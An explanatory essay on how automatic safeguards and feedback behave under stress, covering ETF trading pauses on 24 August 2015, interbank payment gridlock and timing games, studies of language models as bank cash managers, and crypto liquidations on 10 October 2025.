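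A trading halt can work well when one large order drives a single share away from its usual price, because traders have time to notice and can still value everything else. Until August 2015, nobody had seen the rule operate during a market-wide fall.

### The opening minutes

Chinese shares had fallen 8.5% overnight. Before US share markets opened at 9:30, E-mini futures dropped to their 5% price limit, and trading in them stopped from 9:25 until the open. The SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) is the main official account of what followed. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprinted its summary.

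The S&P 500 fund SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it had risen above its opening price. Its holdings fell by as much as 8%, so SPY's price stayed fairly close to their value. However, QQQ, a fund that tracks the 100 largest non-financial companies on Nasdaq, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37.

Many smaller funds fell further. Wilson and colleagues found that 320 exchange-traded products, about one in five, fell more than 20% at their lowest, while 4.5% of NYSE-listed shares fell that far. Many of the low prices were probably far below the value of the funds' holdings, because an unleveraged fund that holds a broad range of shares can't lose more than those shares do on average. Some of the other products use leverage or hold volatile assets, which may explain their falls.

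Prices for the holdings were also unreliable. On volatile days the NYSE relies on human dealers to open many of its stocks, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks. The rest were already trading on other exchanges, but the published S&P 500 index used Friday's closing price for every stock that had not opened on its main exchange. As in 1987, the index therefore understated the fall. It showed a drop of only 5.2%, too small to trigger a market-wide halt.

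Meanwhile, investors rushed to sell at any price. Between 9:30 and 10:00, market orders in funds on NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most US funds, were 7.7 times their July level. Many had probably begun as small investors' stop orders. The SEC found that the number of fund shares on offer near the best prices was more than 90% below normal in the opening minutes. If market depth falls by 90%, the feedback gain rises tenfold, so a rule's gain would go from a negligible 0.05 to 0.5.

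### A fund with three shares, one of them paused

An invented example shows how a pause in one share can spread to a fund. The fund holds one share each of companies A, B and C, whose shares closed on Friday at $40, $30 and $30. On Monday all three open 5% lower, at $38, $28.50 and $28.50, so the fund correctly opens at $95. Heavy selling then pushes C down 10% to $25.65, the bottom of its band, and trading in C pauses.

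A market maker still knows that A and B are worth $66.50 together. It thinks C might reopen anywhere between $20 and $28.50, which puts the fund's value between $86.50 and $95. If it buys the fund, it can hedge by shorting A and B, but not C, so it assumes the worst price for C, subtracts another $2 for the risk it can't hedge, and lowers its bid to $84.50. That is below the fund's price band, so sellers have no buyer within the band, and the fund pauses too.

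| Time | What happens | Fund's price | Value of its holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | The fund opens with a 10% band, so it can't trade below $85.50 | $95.00 | $95.00 |
| 9:38 | C pauses and the market maker lowers its offer | falling | $86.50 to $95.00 |
| 9:40 | The fund reaches the bottom of its band and pauses | $85.50 | $86.50 to $95.00 |
| 9:43 | C reopens at $28 | paused | $94.50 |
| 9:45 | The fund reopens, at most 1% above its last price | $86.36 | $94.50 |
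| 9:46 | The fund reaches the top of its new 5% band and pauses again | $90.68 | $94.50 |
| 9:51 | The fund reopens and returns to its value | $94.50 | $94.50 |

The 1% limit at 9:45 was a second safeguard. NYSE Arca kept the price in a reopening auction within 1% of the last price, for anything above $50, to prevent trades at absurd prices. Here the last price was wrong, so the auction set a new reference price more than $8 below the fund's value. The price band had also narrowed from 10% to 5% at 9:45, so the fund could fall 10% before its first pause but rise only 5% before the next. One market maker told the NYSE that the bands let prices fall faster at the open than they could recover afterwards.

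When the fund pauses, the problem can also spread to other funds, because market makers often hedge one fund with a similar one. But a single paused share matters much less in a real fund. If a fund divides its money equally among 500 companies, 20% uncertainty about one company's share price makes the fund's value uncertain by only 0.04%. The loop therefore requires many unreliable prices at once.

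### How much the pauses contributed

Trading in company shares was paused only 217 times on 24 August, and 136 of those pauses were in lightly traded Nasdaq companies. Late openings at the NYSE affected far more of the funds' holdings. They can't explain what happened to QQQ, though, because every company it held had opened on Nasdaq at 9:30. The NYSE had an interest in pointing this out, since some fund companies blamed its late openings, but the opening times are on record.

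In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) looked for other causes by comparing 926 funds, 231 of which paused. The quarter of funds with the largest jump in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The same ratio was five for the drop in the number of waiting orders and 21 for correlation with the S&P 500. Their model also perfectly sorted 20 very similar funds into those that paused and those that didn't, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model had four variables and only 20 cases.

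Gerig and Murphy measured the drop in waiting orders during the first minute of trading, before most of the day's pauses, so the pauses can't have caused most of it. Many market makers told the NYSE that they had wanted to buy more that morning but that rules or their own controls got in the way. Several of the obstacles they named were safeguards:

- The price limit on futures took away their usual hedge.
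- Restrictions on short selling, which begin after a 10% fall, covered more than 2,000 securities and made other hedges harder.
- Some firms hit the risk limits they had set under the SEC's 2010 rule on brokers' controls, the one Knight had broken.
- Traders worried that a market-wide halt would leave them stuck with their positions.
- They also feared that exchanges would cancel their purchases but not their sales.
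- Some programs shut down because their designers had set them to treat very large gaps between a fund and its holdings as faulty data.

The last of these is a particular problem, because a fund most needs arbitrageurs when the gap is large. However, all these explanations come from the market makers themselves, and blaming a rule is easier than admitting they chose to withdraw. Some firms had also left the market during the Flash Crash, before the short-selling restrictions and the rule on brokers' controls took effect.

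The case against the pauses is stronger for the period when prices were recovering. In *US Equity Market Structure*, a paper from the fund manager BlackRock, Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) counted 773 pauses caused by rising prices and 505 caused by falling ones. According to Wilson and colleagues, 88% of the pauses caused by rising prices came after the bands narrowed at 9:45, or about 680 pauses, more than half of the day's total. Some of these prices may have risen too far, but many of the pauses must have delayed a return to sensible prices.

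The reopening procedures made this worse. On NYSE Arca, 79 products paused five or more times. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reported that SEC staff found the exchange's tight auction limits had slowed the rebound. Some exchanges held orders that arrived during a pause, while others sent them back to the broker, according to *Traders, Start Your Engines*, an article by the fund industry's trade association, ICI. Waiting orders left out of an auction could push the price straight into another pause.

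Another fault affected thinly traded funds at the open. If nobody traded in the opening auction, the first reference price was the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. Suppose a fund is worth $100, but the best offers are $60 to buy and $102 to sell. The midpoint is $81, so even a 10% price band would allow trades only up to $89.10. A buyer willing to pay close to the fund's real value would trigger a pause.

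Still, the rules prevented some of the damage of 2010. Exchanges canceled only about 20 trades, compared with more than 20,000 after the Flash Crash, and a ban on stub quotes kept shares from selling for a cent. The rest of the trades stood, including those in which investors' stop orders sold funds for far less than the funds' holdings were worth.

### Changes to the rules

On 8 September NYSE Arca widened the price limits for its opening auctions. In December 2015 it proposed widening the limits for reopening auctions too, which would raise the limit for securities above $50 from 1% to 3% (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*, 2015). The exchange also arranged for pauses to continue automatically while buy and sell orders were badly out of balance. According to the fund company Global X, exchanges later standardized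 their reopenings and aligned their rules on canceling trades with the price bands.

The NYSE changed its opening rule so that dealers could open more stocks electronically on volatile days. It estimated that the new rule would have required manual openings in 573 stocks on 24 August instead of 2,647. It also stopped accepting stop orders, but this probably had little effect because brokers can hold those orders and send the exchange an ordinary sell order when the stop price is reached.

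The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Operating Committee, which runs the price-band system, describes two further changes. If a security opens without a trade, its first reference price is now the previous day's close. Wilson and colleagues had expected this change to remove 80% to 90% of spurious pauses. The bands are also no longer doubled at the open. In the three-share example, the fund would now pause at $90.25 instead of $85.50. Even with the old 1% auction limit, it could reopen at $91.15 and trade as high as $95.71, so it could return to $94.50 without a second pause.

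### Later tests

The fall in March 2020 put US markets under severe strain, but it is weak evidence of whether these repairs work, because market-wide halts interrupted all share trading on four days that month.

The committee's figures for 2025 are more useful because they cover the worldwide sell-off after President Trump announced new tariffs on 2 April, when Asian markets again fell before New York opened (Bloomberg, *Wall Street Traders Look Back on 2025’s Most-Wild Market Swings*, 2025). Trading paused 10,763 times that year, up from 8,787 in 2024. Going by the daily averages, only about 450 of those pauses were in funds, even though there were more than twice as many funds as in 2015. The committee doesn't give separate figures for April, but even if all 450 had happened on one day, they would be less than half the 1,061 recorded on 24 August 2015.

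The figures also suggest that funds came under pressure on a few days but that few of them paused. On at least nine days out of ten, no heavily traded fund reached the edge of its band between 9:45 and 3:35. Yet over the year this happened an average of 6.4 times a day, so the events must have been concentrated on a few days. About one in 20 led to a pause. In the rest, buyers or sellers responded within 15 seconds.

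The rule changes may not explain all of the improvement. After August 2015, many market makers told the NYSE that they had changed their programs so they could keep pricing funds while trading in some of the holdings was paused. The April 2025 shock was also different from the one in August 2015.

The price bands still apply only from 9:30 am to 4:00 pm. On 24 August 2015, 366 securities reached their lowest price of the day before the opening, when no bands applied. US exchanges have scheduled overnight trading to begin in December 2026, and in May the committee was preparing a proposal for price bands between 9 pm and 4 am.

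## Payment systems: banks that wait for each other's money

Payments between banks can stop even when every bank is solvent and willing to pay. Suppose again that three banks owe each other $100m in a circle, A to B, B to C and C to A, but that this time none of them has any cash. Each bank is due to receive exactly what it owes, but in a real-time gross settlement (RTGS) system the payments are in gridlock, because A can't pay until C does, C is waiting for B, and B is waiting for A.

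### Searching the queue

A program with access to all three payments can check that each bank would receive as much as it pays, then settle all three at once. This settles $300m of payments without any cash. Such a program is usually called a liquidity-saving mechanism. According to Bech (2008) in *Intraday Liquidity Management*, a number of RTGS systems that lend against collateral have added one to offset queued payments between two banks or among several.

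Real debts rarely match exactly. Suppose A owes B $100m, B owes C $90m and C owes A $80m. If all three payments settle together, A pays $20m more than it receives, while B and C each receive $10m more than they pay. The banks can then settle $270m of payments with $20m in cash from A. If they paid one at a time, they would need at least $100m between them.

A simple way to search a longer queue is to assume that every payment in it settles at the same time and calculate each bank's resulting balance. If a bank would be overdrawn, the program removes one of its payments and calculates again, repeating this until no bank is overdrawn. The order of removal can determine whether any payments settle. Suppose A has its $20m and also owes Bank D $50m, which leaves it $50m short. If the program removes A's payment to D, the other three settle as before. But it might remove A's payment to B instead,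 perhaps because that payment joined the queue last. B then can't pay C, so the program removes B's payment as well. C then can't pay A, and nothing settles because A's $20m isn't enough to pay D.

The program would have to test every combination of payments to be sure of finding the best one, and a queue of 40 payments has more than a trillion combinations. A program that has to finish within seconds needs shortcuts, which can miss a solution.

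The program also can't offset a payment that a bank hasn't submitted. If B keeps its payment to C in its internal queue, the system's queue contains only A's payment to B and C's payment to A, and neither A nor C has the cash to pay. Offsetting works only if banks submit their payments early enough to be in the system's queue at the same time, and banks often have a reason to wait.

### The payment-timing game

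Bech and Garratt (2003) analyzed this choice as a game between two banks in *The intraday liquidity management game*, and Bech set it out again in 2008. Each bank must pay the other $1 that day, either in the morning or in the afternoon. Both start with empty accounts, so a bank that pays before the other must borrow from the central bank. Waiting until the afternoon costs a bank D, because its customers may demand compensation or go elsewhere.

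If the central bank lends for free, both banks pay in the morning. But free credit gives them no reason to limit their overdrafts, and the central bank bears the loss if one fails, so central banks usually charge in one of two ways. Most lend against collateral, which costs the bank C per half-day because it can't use those securities for anything else. The Federal Reserve has charged a fee on overdrafts since 1994. In the model, a bank pays a fee F if its account is overdrawn at noon or at the end of the day.

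The table shows the costs in cents when C and F are both 5 and D is 2.

| When the banks pay | A's cost with collateral | B's cost with collateral | A's cost with a fee | B's cost with a fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the morning | C = 5 | C = 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A in the morning, B in the afternoon | 2C = 10 | D = 2 | F = 5 | D = 2 |
| A in the afternoon, B in the morning | D = 2 | 2C = 10 | D = 2 | F = 5 |
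| Both in the afternoon | C + D = 7 | C + D = 7 | D = 2 | D = 2 |

When the central bank requires collateral, a bank has to post securities before it can pay in the morning. It gets them back at noon if the other bank also pays in the morning, but if the other bank waits, the central bank keeps them all day.

Bank A saves 3 cents by waiting, whatever B does. If B pays in the morning, waiting cuts A's cost from 5 cents to 2, and if B waits, it cuts A's cost from 10 cents to 7. The same is true for B, so both wait and each has a cost of 7 cents, although the cost would have been only 5 cents each if both had paid in the morning. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever C is larger than D.

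With a fee, if both banks pay in the morning, their payments cancel out before anyone checks for overdrafts at noon. A should do whatever it expects B to do. If B pays early, paying early costs A 0 and waiting costs 2, and if B waits, waiting costs A 2 and paying early costs 5. Both paying early and both waiting are stable outcomes, because neither bank gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone.

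The outcome depends on what each bank expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pay early with probability p, paying early costs A an average of (1 − p) × 5 cents, while waiting always costs 2 cents. Paying early is cheaper only if p is above 60%. A rumor of computer trouble at B that lowers A's estimate from 65% to 55% would therefore make A wait, even if B is fine. If the fee were 3 cents instead of 5, the threshold would be 33%. Bech uses a probability of 50% as the benchmark, at which banks pay early if the fee is less than twice the cost of delay.

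An offsetting program that runs in the morning improves the collateral game. If both banks submit early, their payments cancel and neither needs collateral, so each bank's cost drops from 5 cents to 0. Waiting is then no longer better in every case, and Bech expects the banks to settle on the early outcome because both prefer it. That may be too hopeful, because if B waits, A still pays 10 cents by going early and 7 by waiting. If A assumes a 50% chance that B goes early, which is Bech's benchmark, going early costs an average of 5 cents and waiting costs 4.5, so a cautious bank would still wait. Jurgilas and Martin find that such a program always leaves banks better off in their model of a system with collateral. They note that Martin and McAndrews had earlier found it can make matters worse in a system with fees.

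Some evidence from real systems fits the model. Switzerland's central bank began offering credit during the day in the autumn of 1999, and the share of payments settled by noon then rose from a third of the day's total to half. Authorities have also tried to change banks' timing directly. When Bech wrote, British banks had to send, on average, half of their payments by noon and three-quarters by 2:30 pm, and the Swiss system charged more for payments sent later in the day.

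The model's weak point is D, the cost of delaying a payment, because nobody outside a bank can observe it. This makes it hard to tell which game the banks are playing. Real banks also deal with each other every day, which gives them reasons to cooperate that a single-round game leaves out. On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, banks sent most of their money between 3:30 and 5:30 pm in 2001. Because so many paid within the same two hours, they could fund much of what they sent from what they had just received, even though the timing resembles the model's late outcome.

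### November 1985: the Bank of New York

A bank can also fail to pay because its computers break down. In 1985 the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in US government bonds for the large Wall Street brokers. It received bonds from the seller's side and passed them on to the buyer's. Whenever bonds arrived, the Federal Reserve's system automatically took the price out of the bank's account and paid the seller. The bank got its money back when it delivered the bonds to the buyer, so it was usually overdrawn only briefly.

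*Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) traces the problem to a flaw in the bank's newly installed software. On Wednesday 20 November the bank handled a record number of transfers, and the software failed at 32,000 transactions. The failure damaged the database that recorded where to send the bonds. On Thursday bonds kept arriving and the Federal Reserve kept paying for them, but the bank couldn't deliver them. Its overdraft passed $20bn by 2:15 pm and was close to $30bn by 8:30 pm.

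The New York Fed learned of a software problem at about 11:30 am, but didn't learn until the afternoon that the bank couldn't deliver bonds. It kept the payment system open until 2:15 am so that the bank could deliver as many bonds as possible and borrow in the market. It then lent the bank $22.6bn, equal to 150% of the bank's assets and the largest such loan up to that time. The bank had also miscalculated its position and overdrew its account by a further $1bn.

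In this case the Federal Reserve automatically supplied the money, so sellers received their cash. Buyers who hadn't received their bonds still had their cash. Volcker (1985), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress he thought that if the New York Fed had refused to pay, sellers would have been short of cash, other banks would have had to overdraw their accounts, and closing a key clearing bank in the middle of the day might have set off "a chain reaction of losses". He also warned against dramatizing the episode, since the loan was fully secured and markets had carried on with little disruption.

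Friday provided a small test of his argument. The bank had not fully recovered and was another $2bn overdrawn by 11 am, so the New York Fed stopped accepting bonds for its account for about an hour and a half. Gerald Corrigan, the New York Fed's president, testified that other firms then became less willing and able to transfer bonds among themselves, although few of them knew about the stoppage during its first hour. A much longer stoppage on Thursday, when far more bonds were in transit, would probably have done more harm.

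Ennis and Price are less sure that the loan was justified. Brokers choose their clearing bank and can insist on good backup systems, but they have less reason to do so if they expect the Federal Reserve to step in. The bank also paid 7.5% on the loan, less than the market rate that day. Volcker had told Congress that the bank's transactions with the Federal Reserve overall fully offset this advantage, and that the bank also bore substantial costs from financing some $25bn of bonds overnight without earning interest on them. But he said the offset happened by chance and suggested that a penalty rate might be appropriate in such cases. The objection to the loan is about how well banks will prepare for the next failure, and it doesn't weaken the case that refusing to pay on Thursday afternoon would have spread the problem.

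### 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged telephone exchanges and computer links in Lower Manhattan and forced large banks to evacuate the buildings from which they sent payments. Several of these banks could still receive money. McAndrews and Potter (2002), in *Liquidity Effects of the Events of September 11, 2001*, show why that is dangerous with an example of three banks:

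| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at the opening | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Payment due | $50 to B | $75 to C | $50 to A |
| Final balance if all three pay | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| Final balance if B can't send | $0 | $100 | $0 |

On a normal day, balances of $100 support payments of $175. If B can't send, A's $50 goes through, but C never gets the money it needs to pay A. Only $50 of payments settle, and B ends up with all the money in the system. Merrouche and Schanz (2009), in *Banks' intraday liquidity management during operational outages*, studied this danger in CHAPS, the British system, where a bank that can't send payments may absorb the other banks' liquidity if they don't monitor their payments to it. Banks can protect themselves by holding back payments to a bank that has stopped sending. But if that bank is only slow, they deprive it of the money it needs to pay.

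The US system had little slack. In August 2001 banks sent more than $1.6trn a day over Fedwire while holding only about $15bn in their accounts at the Federal Reserve, so each dollar changed hands more than 100 times a day. McAndrews and Potter wanted to know how much of this depended on banks responding to each other's payments. They described a bank's payments P as

P = a + bR

where R is what the bank has recently received, a is what it would send anyway, and b is how strongly it responds to receipts. They estimated b from the minute-by-minute payments of 20 large banks, using each bank's receipts over the previous 15 minutes and allowing for its opening balance and earlier payments.

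| Day in 2001 | Response to receipts (b) | Value sent | Banks' opening balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 0.765 | about $1,600bn | about $15bn |
| Tuesday 11 September | 0.229 | $1,216bn | $13bn |
| Wednesday 12 September | 0.358 | $1,696bn | $44bn |
| Thursday 13 September | 0.199 | $1,952bn | $104bn |
| Friday 14 September | 0.599 | $2,009bn | $121bn |
| Monday 17 September | 1.190 | $2,312bn | $111bn |

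In a system of two identical banks, each bank's receipts are the other's payments, so P = a + bP, which gives P = a / (1 − b). This is the feedback formula with b in place of the gain g. Every dollar a bank is willing to send unprompted leads to about $4.30 of payments when b is at its normal value of 0.765, and $1.30 when b is 0.229. These multiples are only illustrative, because the estimates compare payments and receipts over different lengths of time, and the formula has no meaningful solution for the value of 1.19 on 17 September.

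A high gain is dangerous in a share market because it multiplies forced sales, but in a payment system it lets banks make very large payments with small balances, and the danger is that the gain will suddenly drop. With b at 0.229, the two banks would have to be willing to send more than three times as much before receiving anything to keep payments at their normal level.

b may have fallen for two reasons. Banks that no longer trusted money to arrive on time may have held on to what they had. Or the damage may have slowed payment approvals, since bank staff often check with one another before paying for a customer who has reached a credit limit. McAndrews and Potter can't fully separate the two, but the timing suggests that caution played a part. Engineers had fixed most of the communications by Friday, but banks were still paying in an unusual pattern that day and held high balances for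 several more days.

Banks normally offset about 20% of the day's payments in each hour between 3:30 and 5:30 pm, but in the days after the attacks they offset only 5% to 10%. According to McAndrews and Potter, a drop of ten percentage points over those two hours could raise the banks' need for liquidity by $163bn, or more than ten times what they normally held.

The Federal Reserve supplied much of the missing money. Around noon on 11 September it announced that it was open and ready to lend. It suspended its overdraft fees and penalties until 21 September, and its staff telephoned banks to encourage them to keep paying. Its direct loans to banks rose from around $200m to about $45bn on 12 September. As markets recovered, it added money by buying securities instead, and those operations grew from $25bn to nearly $100bn. Neely (2001) put banks' deposits at the Federal Reserve on 12 September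 at $102bn, more than five times the average for the previous ten Wednesdays.

The table suggests that the added money restored the volume of payments before banks resumed their usual response to incoming payments. On Wednesday and Thursday, banks sent at least as much as usual even though they barely responded to what they received. They were paying out of the new balances, and each dollar changed hands fewer than 40 times on Wednesday and fewer than 20 on Thursday. By the following Monday the response was above normal, which McAndrews and Potter attribute to cheap money and a backlog of unsent payments. Repairs to the banks' systems were under way at the same time, so the figures can't show how quickly normal payments would have resumed without the Federal Reserve.

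The timing game may explain why lending helped. When a central bank waives its fee, F drops to zero and paying early costs nothing even if the other bank waits, so a bank doesn't need to guess what others will do.

### A language model as cash manager

Banks already use programs with fixed rules for simple choices, such as when to release small payments that aren't urgent. Researchers have begun to test whether AI could take over more of the work. One approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually shifts toward those that score best. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), reports that Castro and co-authors used this method in 2025 to train two simulated banks that exchange payments. The researchers wrote every cost into the score as a number, and the simulated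 banks needed extensive training before they learned to hold money in reserve.

Aldasoro and Desai tried a quicker method. They used o3, an OpenAI language model with no special training for this work. In each of three tasks, they described a situation in a few sentences and asked what a bank's cash manager should do. They ran each task ten times.

| Task | Most common answer | Times given |
|---|---|---|
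| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may come next period. | Hold back both $1 payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10 and payments of $1 and $2 waiting. There is a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period. | Send the $1 and hold back the $2 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must decide how much liquidity to buy for the day at 1.5%. It has $5 to pay now and will probably owe an urgent $10 later, and it has a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each of the two periods. | Buy $5 | 8 of 10 |

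Aldasoro and Desai conclude that a general-purpose model can follow sensible cash-management practice and could automate routine choices under human supervision. The model's answers are consistent, but the details are less reassuring.

In the first task, they varied the chance of the urgent payment. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs at 50%, in all ten at 0.5%, and in seven at 0.1%. The prompt didn't specify the cost of a delay. If holding back the small payments costs $1, doing so at a 0.5% chance makes sense only if delaying the urgent payment would cost at least $200. Aldasoro and Desai interpret the result as showing a clear precautionary motive, but it could equally mean that the model largely ignored the probability.

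The second answer is hard to defend. After sending $1, the bank has $9 left, which is too little for the urgent payment unless the $2 arrives. If the $2 arrives, the bank could have sent the $2 payment instead and still had $10. Sending the larger payment therefore carries the same risk of falling short and settles twice as much. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the choice is not fully optimal. The model gave the same answer when they lowered the chance of receiving money to 10%, although sending the $1 then leaves a 45% chance of being unable to make the urgent payment, compared with no such risk if the bank sends nothing.

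Buying $5 of liquidity in the third task is a good answer given the stated costs, but the model's reasoning contains an error. The model estimated the risk of having to borrow later at 0.045%, assuming this would happen only if both incoming payments failed to arrive. But one missing payment is enough to leave the bank short when the urgent $10 falls due, so the risk is about 1.8%, or 40 times the model's estimate. The answer is still good because, even at 1.8%, the expected cost of borrowing is lower than the cost of another $5 of liquidity.

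In a further test, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser filled in a questionnaire about similar situations without help. On questions about possible fraud, such as several $50m transfers from a client who normally sends between $1m and $5m, the agent tended to ask for a human decision.

Newer models may avoid these mistakes, although Aldasoro and Desai report that GPT-5, o3's successor in ChatGPT, gave consistent results on the main tasks.

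### When every bank has the same cash manager

The prompts also gave the chance of incoming money as a fixed number. In a real system, that chance depends on what other banks' cash managers decide. Suppose the same model runs two banks with $10 each, and each has two $1 payments waiting to go to the other. Going by its answers in the first task, each copy would hold back its payments to protect its $10. That choice looks prudent when one copy is tested alone, but here it would produce gridlock. If both banks paid instead, each would send $2, receive $2 and still have $10 for an urgent payment.

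More accurate calculations wouldn't necessarily stop banks from waiting. In the collateral game, waiting is cheaper for a bank whatever the other one does, so a model that perfectly minimizes its own bank's costs will wait. In the fee game with the costs above, a bank pays early if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do so. Human cash managers will differ in their estimates, so some will pay early and supply the others with money. Identical models with the same information may all calculate the same estimate, so that every bank waits if it is 55% and pays early if it is 65%. The outcome could be better or worse than with human managers, but it would be more extreme, and a small piece of news could change every bank's decision at once.

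Aldasoro and Desai write that their results cover only a bank's own costs and risks. They list synchronized behavior among similar systems as a danger and propose placing many such agents in a full simulation of a payment system to study gridlock. In *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems*, Danisman, Desai and colleagues (2026) have since studied how several agents affect one another.

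Other work applies related ideas to customers instead of banks. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulates several banks whose depositors are language models. In *AgentBank*, Xiang et al. (2026) estimate that AI agents which pool their money need 52% to 77% less idle cash than agents with separate wallets.

A simulation of banks could measure b, the quantity that McAndrews and Potter estimated for 2001. Researchers could let language models run 20 banks, stop one bank from sending payments, and measure how far b falls at the other 19 and how much central-bank money it takes to get payments moving again.

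## 10 October 2025: automatic liquidations in crypto markets

On a crypto exchange, programs check every trader's margin around the clock. They sell the positions of traders who fall short, and if the sales raise too little, they take the difference from traders who have made money. Nobody approves the individual steps. On Friday 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, these programs closed positions reportedly worth more than $19bn in about 24 hours.

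### Futures that never expire

Most of the positions were in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and have no end date. The economist Robert Shiller proposed such contracts in 1993, and the exchange BitMEX launched the first in 2016. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that centralized exchanges handled about $58.5trn of them in 2024, more than three times their trading in the cryptocurrencies themselves. Some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125 times, compared with 10 to 15 times for index futures in Chicago.

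The price of an ordinary future has to match the price of its underlying asset on the day it expires. A perpetual future never expires, so its holders make regular payments to each other, called funding, to keep its price close to the currency's. When the contract trades above the currency's price, traders who have bet on a rise (longs) pay those who have bet on a fall (shorts), which encourages selling, and when it trades below, the shorts pay the longs.

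The exchange also needs a price for checking margin. If it used the price of the last trade, one odd order could bankrupt many traders. Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026) describe the usual solution in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*. The exchange estimates the contract's fair value, called the mark price, and anchors it to an index of prices from markets where people trade the currency itself. The mark price and the index can still diverge under stress, and the index is unreliable if it depends too much on one market.

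### From one liquidation to the next

Suppose a trader buys 1,000 contracts at $100 with a leverage of ten, so the collateral is $10 a contract. The exchange requires a maintenance margin of 0.5% of the position's current value. It liquidates the position at the price p where the remaining collateral equals that margin:

10 − (100 − p) = 0.005p, so p = 90 / 0.995 = $90.45.

A fall of about 9.5% therefore triggers liquidation. The liquidation program then has to sell 1,000 contracts before the price falls another 45 cents to $90, at which point the collateral would be used up.

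A second trader bought 1,000 contracts at $99, also with tenfold leverage. When the price reaches $90.45, the order book contains offers to buy 300 contracts at $90.40, 300 at $90.00, 400 at $89.50, 200 at $89.00, 300 at $88.00 and 500 at $87.00. Selling the first position uses up the first three offers and lowers the price to $89.50. If the mark price follows, the exchange liquidates the second position too.

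| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidation begins at | $90.45 | $89.55 |
| Collateral runs out at | $90.00 | $89.10 |
| Average sale price | $89.92 | $87.70 |
| Loss beyond the collateral | $80 | $1,400 |

The second loss is more than 17 times the first, although the positions are the same size, because the first sale took the best offers. The selling can also spread between currencies when positions share collateral. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) calls shared collateral cross-margining and contrasts it with isolated margin, where each position has its own collateral and a loss on one token doesn't force the sale of another.

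An exchange builds up an insurance fund from fees to pay for losses beyond the collateral. Chitra cites mid-2025 estimates of about $300m for OKX's fund and $150m for Bybit's. When the fund runs out, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which closes profitable positions to cover the shortfall.

In the example, suppose the fund is empty and the price drops to $87 before the program can sell the second position. The exchange then picks a trader who shorted 1,000 contracts at $100 and closes that position against the bankrupt one at $89.10, the price at which the bankrupt position's collateral ran out. The short seller earns $10.90 a contract instead of $13 and no longer has a position. Most exchanges rank profitable traders by percentage profit times leverage and start with the highest score. Chitra estimates that well over 95% of perpetual trading takes place on exchanges that use this ranking.

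### The evening of 10 October

According to Ved's *The Great De-Leveraging*, markets were already nervous because China had tightened its limits on rare-earth exports the day before. The timeline below combines the investment firm Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*, AMBCrypto's report of what the exchange Binance disclosed, and the reconstruction by Chitra and colleagues. The 21:15 figure comes from the data firm Amberdata, via CoinGecko.

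| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | Trump threatens 100% tariffs on China |
| 20:50–21:20 | Bitcoin falls about 10% and ether about 13% |
| 21:15 | Exchanges liquidate $3.21bn of positions in one minute |
| 21:16–21:27 | The exchange Hyperliquid uses auto-deleveraging in about 16 rounds |
| 21:18–21:51 | Binance's customers have trouble moving money between their accounts |
| 21:36–22:15 | Binance's index prices for three tokens, including USDe, are wrong |
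| 21:42–21:51 | USDe reaches its low on Binance, about $0.65 |

The order books thinned early. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) measured the effective number of firms offering to trade each token, giving more weight to larger providers. The average fell from 8.7 at 18:00 to 2.8 at 21:00, when 73% of tokens had fewer than three. It recovered to 6.9 by midnight. The measure requires records of who placed each offer, which are available on exchanges that run entirely on a public blockchain, so it provides little information about Binance.

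USDe is a token that its issuer, Ethena, intends to be worth a dollar. Ethena kept redeeming it throughout the evening, and it traded at about a dollar on most other exchanges. On Binance, WBETH and BNSOL, tokens that represent holdings of ether and solana, fell 80% to 90% below the value of those holdings.

Bitcoin lost more than 14% from its high that day, and some smaller currencies fell much further. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that ATOM briefly dropped from $4 to $0.001 on Binance. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports that Binance attributed such falls partly to buy orders that customers had left in place for years. These orders had much the same effect as the one-cent stub quotes in the Flash Crash.

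### How complete the $19bn figure is

The $19bn total comes from the data site Coinglass and measures the size of the positions, not the money traders lost. At a leverage of ten, traders would have posted about $1.9bn of collateral for those positions.

Other counts differ widely. Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* found $9.89bn in liquidations over 14 hours. NewsBTC's *Crypto crash $19.5 billion wiped out in record-breaking liquidation event* attributes $10.3bn to Hyperliquid alone, while CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash* gives Binance about $2.4bn. That figure is surprisingly low for the largest crypto exchange and may leave out a great deal. Researchers can't easily check it, because Binance has stopped publishing its files of individual liquidations, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

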